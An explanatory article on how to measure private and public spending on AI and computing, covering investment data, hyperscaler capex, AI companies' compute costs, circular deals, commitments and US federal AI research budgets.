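# Private and public spending on AI and computing, and how it relates to progress in AI capability

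## What counts as spending on AI, and why private and public money are compared

Spending on artificial intelligence (AI) is money paid to develop AI models and to build and run the computers they need. Private spending comes from companies and their investors, and public spending comes from governments, mostly as research grants, contracts and purchases of equipment. In the 1950s the US government paid for most of the country's computing, but today companies do. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

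### What the money buys

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. In training, computers adjust those numbers by working through data. Inference is running the finished model, whether for a customer or a researcher. A company pays for training before it knows what the model will earn, whereas its inference bill grows with use. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which analysts count either in operations or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power as a given mix of chips.

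Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that $4.1 billion of that went on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute for inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures rest on press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish fuller accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, and staff made up about 15 and 23 percent of their expenses. None of the three breakdowns lists data separately, although AI companies certainly pay for it. Mercor, which connects AI companies with experts who help train models, was valued at $10 billion in October 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute.

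Compute comes from data centers, which are buildings full of chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The up-front cost is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years.

To add up-front and yearly costs together, an analyst has to convert the up-front cost into a yearly one, usually with a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the annual cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, so $10 billion of servers costs $2.4 billion a year and a $10 billion building costs $1.3 billion. The whole data center then costs about $8.5 billion a year, 60 percent of it for servers. Electricity costs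 only about $0.6 billion under the model's assumptions about prices and use. The total depends heavily on how long the computing equipment stays useful, rising to about $13 billion a year with a three-year life and falling to $7 billion with a seven-year life.

Estimates of the up-front cost also depend on how they are calculated. Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers uses a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The figure for the full cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of that power. A "cost per gigawatt" in a news story could refer to either measure. Economists who have only construction statistics often assume that the building accounts for one quarter of the cost of a new data center and the equipment for three quarters, a cruder rule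 that *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes as standard.

### The path of a dollar

Suppose an investor puts one dollar into Anthropic, and Anthropic divides it among its expenses as it did its spending in 2025. The whole dollar counts as private AI investment, which is money that investors put into privately held AI companies. About 70 cents goes to compute. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rent most of their computers from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those 70 cents are compute spend for the AI company and revenue for the provider. The provider has usually already bought the servers and the building. It reported that purchase as capital expenditure (capex), perhaps in an earlier year, and earns the money back from rent.

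If the rent exactly covered the data center's costs (in practice a provider also wants a profit), 42 of the 70 cents would pay for servers. Part of those 42 cents goes to the chipmaker, so the same money appears again in the chipmaker's revenue. NVIDIA, the largest chipmaker, had data center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter ended October 25, 2026.

Adding the investment, the compute spend and the server purchases gives $1.00 + $0.70 + $0.42 = $2.12, even before the chipmaker's revenue is included, although the investor paid only one dollar. Each statistic is correct for its own stage, but adding them counts the same money two or three times. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy (2026)*, a study of how AI enters the national accounts, explains that the figures overlap because the data center is the cloud provider's product, probably the AI company's largest input cost, and the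 chipmaker's main source of demand.

| Stage | Usual statistic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Investor to AI company | Private AI investment | Capex of listed companies |
| AI company to cloud provider | Annual compute spend | Staff, data, and computers that the AI company owns |
| Cloud provider to builders and suppliers | Capex | Electricity, wages and other running costs |
| Server buyer to chipmaker | Data center revenue | Buildings, power equipment, and other makers' chips |

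Google and Meta, however, mostly own their AI computers, so their laboratories pay no rent to train a model, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the companies' capex is for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest owners of data centers are called hyperscalers, a term that usually covers Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, though some sources use a shorter list. They accounted for $49 billion of the $89 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The rest came from smaller cloud companies, other businesses and government-backed projects.

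Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. Fortune (2025) described cases in which Nvidia invests in a company such as OpenAI, that company buys services from a cloud provider Nvidia has also invested in, and the provider buys or leases Nvidia's chips. Many of these deals are too small for Nvidia to have to report. Similarly, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. The same money can therefore raise the figures for investment, cloud revenue and chip sales, so these figures can overstate how much money comes from outside these companies.

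### Flows, totals and growth rates

An annual flow is what someone spends in one year; a cumulative total is the sum over all the years so far. Nominal dollars are the dollars people actually paid at the time, and inflation-adjusted (or real) dollars convert every year's spending to the prices of one chosen year. Suppose a company spends $10 billion in its first year and doubles the amount each year, while prices rise by 3 percent a year:

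| Year | Annual flow, nominal ($bn) | Cumulative total, nominal ($bn) | Annual flow in year-1 dollars ($bn) | Base-10 logarithm of nominal flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 19.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 37.7 | 1.6 |

In the third year the company can truthfully report $40 billion for the year or $70 billion in total so far, but only the $40 billion can be compared with a rival's annual figure. Using totals instead of annual figures can greatly change a comparison. Private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, but less than six times China's over the whole period from 2013 to 2025, according to Stanford HAI's figures.

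Inflation hardly matters over three years of such fast growth, but the same 3 percent a year would multiply prices about elevenfold over the 81 years from 1945, when the first American electronic computer began work, to 2026. Many series for recent years are nominal, including Our World in Data's (2026) series for Nvidia's revenue, so an analyst must adjust them for inflation before comparing them with budgets from the 1950s. Companies' fiscal years can also differ from calendar years. Nvidia's fiscal year 2026, for example, ran from about February 2025 to January 2026.

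The last column of the table shows why charts of AI spending often have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Each doubling adds the same 0.3 to the logarithm, so steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and a bend in the line means growth has sped up or slowed down. On an ordinary scale, steady doubling looks like a sudden jump in the latest year, no matter which year the chart ends. At an annual growth rate g, spending doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The hyperscalers' capex has been growing by about 70 percent a year, so it doubles roughly every 16 months.

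Annualized figures also cause confusion because they scale a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI annualizes to nearly $40 billion. It reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, so it would have to spend about $21 billion in the fourth to reach $40 billion for the calendar year.

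Comparisons between private and public money are open to all of these errors at once. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that venture capital, corporate capex, public research funding and total fixed investment are separate statistical categories, and that mixing them can exaggerate how exceptional AI investment is. Public spending figures can also mislead because announcements often give a contract's ceiling, the most it could ever pay, rather than the obligation, which is the money the government has legally committed.

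### From public to private computing

Computing began largely at public expense. In 1943 the US Army backed ENIAC, a room-sized machine of about 18,000 vacuum tubes, because it needed artillery tables faster than people could calculate them. The historian Matthew Hersch told Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) that "in the absence of American government support, the digital electronic computer would not exist," though the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concedes that history cannot show what would have happened without that support. The council found that government money made up roughly three-quarters of the computer field between 1945 and 1960, and that federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s. By the early 1960s the commercial industry no longer depended on government funding and purchases, but federal agencies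 kept paying for long-range research, including much of the AI work that companies had scaled back because products were too far off. Companies' ownership of AI supercomputers later rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent, according to Epoch AI research reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*

### What the comparison is for

One reason to compare private and public spending is to learn who can build and inspect frontier systems, the most capable models of their time. Few organizations can afford the compute to develop such a model, and outsiders who want to test one thoroughly need compute, skilled staff and access to the model. Marciniak cites Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that purely academic teams make up a shrinking share of the work in fields that need much compute, and warned that the gap may reduce independent scrutiny of influential systems. Smaller models,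 rented computers and freely downloadable models lower the barrier somewhat. But a university or government agency that depends on a company's computers or goodwill is in a weak position to check that company's work.

Another reason is to find out whether spending predicts capability. If it does, budgets and construction plans give some warning of what models will be able to do in a few years. Epoch AI calls the growth of compute the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier, but notes that the developers with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models. Progress could continue for years on a flat budget, since chips improve and constant yearly spending can still add to the stock of them. Algorithmic progress, which lets the same compute yield a more capable model, can also make capability rise faster than spending.

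For investors, AI spending pays off only if it earns a profit, and some economists doubt that it will earn enough. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has modeled AI investment as a race in which each company spends more because its rivals do. In the model, the sector's total payoff, less the cost of investment, shrinks as the race intensifies and could turn negative in bad scenarios (Fortune, 2026). *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, estimates over-investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level. This estimate depends on the assumptions of a calibrated model, so it is a reason for concern more than a measurement of waste.

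A government has to judge its spending differently than a firm does. The National Research Council argued that the results of fundamental research are often too general for any single firm to capture their value, so industry has little reason to fund the research and the public has good reason to fund it. A program can therefore be worthwhile for the public even if it earns its funder nothing, and a private investment can benefit users even if its backers lose money.

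### The order of work

To compare private and public spending, an analyst first builds a private series, one stage of the industry at a time, to avoid counting any dollar twice. The analyst then builds a public series that separates obligations from ceilings. Dividing one series by the other is fair only if both cover the same years, places and kinds of spending, in the same dollars.

Analysts then compare spending with a measure of AI capability. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Another is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Spending and capability can rise together without one causing the other, so analysts also have to separate the effect of spending from algorithmic progress and other causes. They often summarize the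 result as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity associated with a one percent change in another.

The analyst next estimates value, starting from revenue and costs for investors and from consumer surplus for users. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to people beyond what they pay for it. Projections of spending and capability come after that, because errors from every earlier step carry over into them. The analyst can then judge which conclusions the spending record supports.

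## Building the private spending series

An analyst can build a series for private AI spending from data on what investors put into AI companies, what hyperscalers spend on data centers and equipment, or what AI companies pay for compute. For 2025, the investment data give $345 billion and the hyperscaler data give nearly $500 billion. The compute data give only $23 billion because they cover just OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures differ mainly because they measure different kinds of spending, so the analyst has to decide which question to answer before choosing a series.

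### Investment in AI companies

Many published totals for AI investment come from the data firm Quid, whose figures Stanford HAI uses in the AI Index. Quid's data cover private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings of shares. The index calls the sum of all four "corporate investment", and in 2025 it reached $581.7 billion, 130 percent more than in 2024. Private investment made up $344.7 billion of that, of which companies in the United States received $285.9 billion. The private figure covers only AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

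News stories may call either total "AI investment", but the smaller one suits most purposes better because the corporate total reflects deal-making more than resources going into AI. Mergers and acquisitions account for $214.4 billion of the difference. When one company buys another, the money usually goes to the previous owners, so the AI company has no more to spend on chips or staff than before.

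Much of the private money also goes to companies that don't build general AI models, such as medical or robotics companies. The category that includes AI models and infrastructure received $143.2 billion, about 42 percent of the private total. A few very large deals also strongly affect each year's total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 equals about 12 percent of that year's private total. A company can spend the money from one round over several years, so a jump in investment doesn't show that spending jumped in the same year.

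Of the 5,505 deals Quid lists for 2025, 324 have no published price. The index's average deal size of $66.5 million equals the private total divided by the other 5,181 deals, so the unpriced deals seem to add nothing to the total. Another dataset, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, fills such gaps with the median of similar deals, according to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024). Because the methods differ, an analyst shouldn't combine early years from one dataset with recent years from the other.

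Data on private investment also leave out debt, which now pays for a good deal of AI infrastructure. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that project. The data also exclude money raised in public offerings, such as the Nasdaq share sale Anthropic has filed for. Recorded private investment could therefore fall in a year when AI companies raise more money than ever.

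Investment data work well for comparing start-up funding between countries or judging how willing investors are to back new companies, but they are a poor guide to how many computers the industry is buying.

### Capex by the hyperscalers

Hyperscaler capex is the better series for tracking the growth of computing infrastructure, but the companies calculate their headline figures differently. Microsoft includes equipment obtained through finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta instead counts its repayments on finance leases, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Microsoft's capex in 2025 was $118 billion, with about $29 billion of it through finance leases, whereas a cash-only series would show $89 billion.

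Epoch AI avoids the mismatch by building its own measure from the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its method has five steps:

1. Collect the quarterly and annual filings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and use the standard accounting tags in them instead of the capex figures from earnings calls.
2. For each quarter, add cash payments for property and equipment to the value of assets obtained through new finance leases.
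3. Estimate the new leases where a company doesn't tag them. For Meta, for example, Epoch AI infers them from changes in the recorded value of leased assets.
4. Convert everything to calendar quarters. Some filings give only a running total for the year, so the analyst subtracts the previous total, and the fourth quarter is the annual figure minus the first three. Oracle's September–November quarter counts as the fourth calendar quarter.
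5. Add up the five companies and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the total.

The last step assumes that capex follows

ln C(t) = a + b·t

where C(t) is capex in quarter t, and b is the growth rate per quarter on the logarithmic scale. Annual growth is then e^(4b) − 1. For the eleven quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's fit gives growth of 72 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 66 to 78 percent. That corresponds to a b of about 0.136, or roughly 14.5 percent growth per quarter. Since the line uses all eleven quarters, one unusual quarter at either end has less influence than it would if the analyst simply compared the first with the last.

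The interval shows how well the line fits past quarters, so it isn't a forecast range. The series also somewhat understates spending because Epoch AI leaves out operating leases, which are ordinary rentals. Cash figures can lag behind deliveries. At the end of 2025, Amazon had acquired more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had not yet paid for.

Epoch AI's fit ends with 2025. For later quarters, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capex of four companies, leaving out Oracle. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The table lists these figures alongside the 2025 figures from Platformonomics, the site where Fitzgerald publishes them.

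| Company | 2025 ($bn) | Third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Guidance for 2026, as of October ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | about 45 (the remainder) | 170 |
| All four | 416 | over 210 | 720–740 |

Guidance is a company's public estimate of what it will spend. If the four companies' 2025 total grew at Epoch AI's rate of 72 percent, it would reach about $716 billion in 2026, so the October guidance is slightly above the trend. The January guidance totaled about $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft, and would have suggested a marked slowdown in growth. Anyone using guidance should therefore give its date. Amazon's figures are also not directly comparable, because its guidance of $220 billion is for cash capex, whereas its $78.7 billion for the third quarter includes finance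 leases.

An analyst also shouldn't attach the four-company figures to the end of a five-company series, because dropping Oracle would look like a fall in spending. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the five companies' capex at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025 and extends the trend to $770 billion in 2026. The simplest solution is to use the same four companies in every year. If Oracle matters to the question, the analyst has to add its capex to the 2026 quarters from Oracle's filings.

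### How much of the capex is for AI

The companies don't publish the AI share of their capex. Part of Amazon's non-AI spending is easy to find because the company reports separate figures for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's capex in 2025, which leaves about $38 billion for warehouses, trucks, satellites and other things. According to Platformonomics, the most common error about Amazon's capex is attributing all of it to AWS. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS spent $51.1 billion, or 65 percent of Amazon's total. Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73 percent, but that would imply a company total of about $70 billion, and the same article gives $78.7 billion. It is therefore safer to calculate the share from the dollar figures.

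Alphabet's spending is harder to divide because Search, YouTube, the cloud business and AI development all use its infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent to data centers. These figures give little indication of how much of the spending was for AI, since Alphabet can use servers for search as well as for training models.

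A rough way to estimate the AI share is to compare spending with its level before the AI boom. Hyperscaler capex roughly quadrupled between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2025. If non-AI capex had stayed at the early-2023 total, it would make up a quarter of capex at the end of 2025, leaving three quarters for AI. This estimate could be too high, because ordinary cloud services and Amazon's warehouses have probably grown since 2023, or too low, because some of the spending in early 2023 was already for AI. A March 2026 Epoch AI *Data Insight* found that AI-related purchases drove Microsoft's recent $68 billion of additions to its physical assets, which suggests that the share is high at Microsoft, at least. Because the share is uncertain, an analyst should publish the full capex total next to any estimate of the AI part.

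Hyperscaler capex also misses AI spending by other owners, including smaller cloud companies and separate entities that own some of the projects hyperscalers have arranged. Meta has put data center projects in Louisiana and Texas into entities in which it holds a 20 percent share. It has committed to pay 20 percent of the projects' expected $41 billion cost and will lease the data centers, with leases starting in 2028 and 2029. The other 80 percent, about $33 billion, therefore falls outside Meta's capex, and Meta's 20 percent may not appear there either.

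### What AI companies spend on compute

The spending measure most closely tied to AI capability is what AI companies themselves pay for compute, because they use it to train and run their models. However, the figures cover few companies. The table's figures up to 2025 come from Stanford HAI, except Anthropic's for 2023, which comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

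| Period | OpenAI ($bn) | Anthropic ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.42 | no figure |
| 2023 | no figure | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 16.3 | 6.8 |
| 2026 | about 50 (planned, full year) | almost 10 (third quarter) |

OpenAI's figure for 2026 is a commitment that Epoch AI reported, and would be about three times what the company spent in 2025. Anthropic's figures for 2026 rest on firmer evidence, because the company had to publish accounts in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 at 55 percent of its $16.3 billion in revenue. That is about $9 billion, which matches the total from earlier press reports for the two quarters. Adding the third quarter brings the nine-month total to about $19 billion.

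You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. Two data points give a similar rate for Anthropic. It spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 92 times as much. The midpoints of those periods are about 3.1 years apart, so spending grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year (92^(1/3.1)).

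The older estimates are less certain. For 2025, Epoch AI took Anthropic's research and training costs from a press report and estimated its inference costs from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. With revenue of $4.5 billion and a margin of 40 percent, the direct cost was $4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion. This treats the whole direct cost as compute, although it could include other items such as customer support. Anthropic's 2026 figures also cover infrastructure, so part of the growth between the two years may come from the wider definition.

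Higher spending can also reflect higher prices. Anthropic's costs for the third quarter of 2026 included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company says this costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts but gives no percentage. If the difference were 50 percent, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, and the quarter's bill would have been about $8.3 billion instead of almost $10 billion. Our World in Data adjusts AI investment with the US Consumer Price Index because no comprehensive price index for AI exists. That adjustment accounts for general inflation but doesn't show how much AI the money bought.

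A company's net loss and total operating expenses can't be used as measures of its spending on compute, because both can include other large costs. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes largely to computing costs. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that compute costs were less than half that size and that most of the loss came from an accounting charge linked to the rising value of the company's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The company's total operating expenses of $17.5 billion also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

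Google and Meta don't appear in the table because they mostly use their own computers. Anthropic's figures may become harder to compare over time because the company is building dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct, to replace some of its short-term compute. Depending on the contracts, part of what is now rent could become lease obligations or capital expenditure.

### Why the three series can't be added

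Besides recording the same money at different stages, the three series can include money that returns to where it began. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are a good example. From 2023 to 2025 Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic is also a customer of AWS, and Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reports payments of $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That figure comes from a source with direct knowledge of the billing. Suppose that Amazon then spent all of this income on new servers:

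| Transaction | Amount ($bn) | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests in Anthropic | 8.0 | Investment in AI companies |
| Anthropic pays AWS for compute | 4.0 | Compute spending |
| Amazon buys servers with the fees | 4.0 | Hyperscaler capex |
| Sum of the three | 16.0 | |

The sum is twice the amount Amazon invested. To find the real total, an analyst can treat Amazon and Anthropic as one group and count only the money that leaves it. Server makers receive $4.0 billion, and Anthropic has $4.0 billion of the investment left for staff and other suppliers, so the group spends at most $8.0 billion. The server purchase is an assumption. Nobody can trace individual dollars, because Anthropic had other investors and customers, but the overlap is the same whichever dollars it used to pay its bills.

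In circular deals like this one, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its services. Amazon's quarterly report lists $18 billion invested in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Even if Anthropic spent the entire investment on AWS, it would cover only about 16 percent of the commitment, and the rest would have to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

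Other suppliers lend money instead of buying shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes from the chip company Broadcom that pay Anthropic's chip rent. The 9 percent interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, so a debt of $1 billion would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years. Anthropic's compute costs in a given year can therefore be much higher than the cash it pays out. A separate entity, with about $35 billion of debt, bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors gathered the details from the filings of four other companies. Because the entity isn't a hyperscaler, its chip purchase isn't part of the hyperscalers' capex.

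### Announced sums and money spent

The largest AI spending figures in the news are mostly plans or commitments. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a project to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centers by 2029. That September OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle. Adding the two figures would count some of the same computers twice, because Oracle is to supply the capacity for Stargate. The contract begins in 2027, so it adds nothing to spending in 2025 or 2026, and then averages $60 billion a year.

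Signed commitments are better evidence than announcements, but they also cover many years. Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, which is more than 22 times its current annualized compute spending. About $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht, or about $105 billion a year, which would still be more than two and a half times the current rate.

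Google is to receive at least $121.3 billion of this money, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it. They are therefore minimum payments, unlike the upper figure for Stargate. They can also change quickly. The first version of the prospectus, a week earlier, put the commitment to Google at $114.5 billion.

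Alphabet's commitments have grown much faster than its capital spending. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet listed $149.1 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, mainly for energy, licenses, technical infrastructure and inventory. By the end of September 2026, its future purchase commitments had reached $924 billion, about six times as much, while its quarterly capex had slightly more than doubled in a year. Some of this money may buy servers that Anthropic rents, so adding the two companies' commitments could count the same computers twice.

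The main series should contain only cash payments and assets from leases that have begun. Signed commitments belong in a separate table, listed by the year the payments are due. Announcements can help identify projects, but their dollar amounts shouldn't enter either table until a contract or filing confirms them. For example, Google's plan to invest $40 billion in Texas through 2027 would already be counted in Alphabet's capex as the company spends the money.

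### Checking a figure: Google's capex in 2025

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported capex of $91.4 billion in 2025 and $52.5 billion in 2024 in its annual report. Fortune (2026) gives the same two figures, Platformonomics gives $91.5 billion for 2025, and Alphabet's own guidance for 2025 had been about $93 billion. The *AI Index Report 2026* greatly overstates the 2025 figure, saying twice that Google reported more than $150 billion.

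The gap might still come from a different definition of capex, such as one that includes leases. Alphabet's finance leases that had already begun are far too small to explain it, with only $2.9 billion in future payments at the end of 2025. Alphabet had also signed leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centers, with future payments of $58.5 billion. Adding that $58.5 billion to capex gives $149.9 billion, which is close to the AI Index's figure. But those payments are spread over leases of up to 25 years that begin between 2026 and 2031, so they can't count as 2025 capex, and Google could not have "reported" them as such.

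The AI Index may have taken the wrong number from its chart of hyperscaler capex. The chart extends to 2026, for which Alphabet first gave guidance of $175 billion to $185 billion, so someone may have read a forecast as a result for 2025. The vertical axis also runs to $400 billion, far more than any one company spent, which suggests that the chart stacks the companies' spending. Someone could then have mistaken the height of the stack for Google's own spending. Neither explanation is certain, but the annual report gives the correct figure.

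With the uncorrected figure of $150 billion, Alphabet's capex would have grown by 186 percent in 2025 instead of 74 percent, and the four-company total would have been about $475 billion instead of $416 billion.

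## Building the public spending series

A public spending series takes more work to assemble than a private one because governments pay for AI through many agencies and in many forms, from research grants to shares in companies. An analyst needs a narrow series for AI and a broad one for all computing research. Excluding classified work, the narrow series for the United States totals $20.4 billion for 2013–2024, and the broad one totals roughly $130 billion for fiscal years 1991–2025.

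Each series should measure spending at one stage. Congress first gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to commit money. The agency creates an obligation when it signs a grant or contract, and the Treasury pays out the cash later, sometimes over several years. A contract's ceiling isn't a stage of spending, since the government may never order that much. Federal fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

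### Federal grants and contracts for AI

The AI Index is the best starting point for the narrow series because it uses obligations and goes back to 2013. Stanford HAI collects records of individual grants, contracts and Other Transaction Agreements (OTAs), flexible deals agencies often use for prototypes. An award can begin as ordinary software work and turn to AI later, so the index includes only obligations made after AI first appears in the award. It also adjusts for money that an agency commits and soon withdraws.

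Suppose an agency obligates $2 million for a database in 2018, then adds $3 million in 2021 to apply machine learning to it. The method counts only the $3 million, in 2021. A cruder method that counted the whole award because part of it involved AI would record $5 million, including the $2 million obligated for the database in 2018.

Stanford HAI charts the result as a running total. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives the annual flow:

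| Year | Running total ($bn) | Annual flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2014 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 2015 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 2016 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2017 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 2018 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 2019 | 2.04 | 0.81 |
| 2020 | 3.28 | 1.24 |
| 2021 | 5.72 | 2.44 |
| 2022 | 9.72 | 4.00 |
| 2023 | 14.59 | 4.87 |
| 2024 | 20.44 | 5.85 |

Annual spending grew by almost 50 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, but by only 20 percent in 2024. Of the $20.4 billion total, $15.9 billion was grants, $3.9 billion was contracts and about $0.65 billion was OTAs. Counting only contracts would therefore miss more than three quarters of the money.

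The main funders also differ between grants and contracts. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, provided 42 percent of the grant money, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) provided 38 percent. The Pentagon accounted for 74 percent of the money in contracts and OTAs, which totaled only $0.81 billion. Including its small share of the grants, the Pentagon paid about $0.7 billion, or 12 percent of the year's total.

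### The AI research budget

Federal agencies also report their AI research budgets through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. NITRD separates core AI, where AI is the main subject, from AI work within other fields, such as robotics or data management. The table combines NITRD's figures for 2023 with later ones from the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026).

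| Fiscal year | Core AI ($bn) | AI in other fields ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.91 | 1.21 | 3.12 | Actual, without $0.08bn of supplemental funds |
| 2024 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 3.91 | Actual |
| 2025 | 2.36 | 1.83 | 4.19 | Estimate |
| 2026 | 1.83 | 0.99 | 2.82 | President's request |

The "actual" figures are final budget authority, which is not quite the same as obligations. To compare them with the AI Index, an analyst can build a calendar-year figure from three quarters of one fiscal year's total and one quarter of the next. For 2024, this gives 0.75 × $3.91 billion + 0.25 × $4.19 billion, or about $3.98 billion.

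The last row is a request, and requests tend to be lower than what agencies end up spending, so the drop of a third overstates the cut. The request for fiscal 2026 was about 15 percent lower than the 2025 request of $3.32 billion. Congress can also appropriate more or less than the president requests.

*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, gives a widely used figure of $3.3 billion for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025. The figure matches the $3.32 billion budget request, which NITRD's website also labels non-defense. But Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* shows that the request included $314 million of core AI money for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and $233 million for the rest of the Pentagon.

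The $3.3 billion figure is still about right, though by coincidence. The later estimate for fiscal 2025 is $4.19 billion, including $324 million for DARPA and $531 million for the rest of the Pentagon, which leaves $3.34 billion for other agencies. That is about a fifth of the $16 billion that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, recommended in 2021 for fiscal 2025.

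MeriTalk reported non-defense requests of $1.5 billion for fiscal 2021 and $1.7 billion for fiscal 2022. The Pentagon began reporting its AI research the year after, so part of the rise to $3.1 billion in 2023 comes from counting that research.

### Contracts that mention AI

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) report a much larger number in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, published by the Brookings Institution. They searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, whose ceilings totaled $91.8 billion. Defense made up 98.9 percent of the ceiling total.

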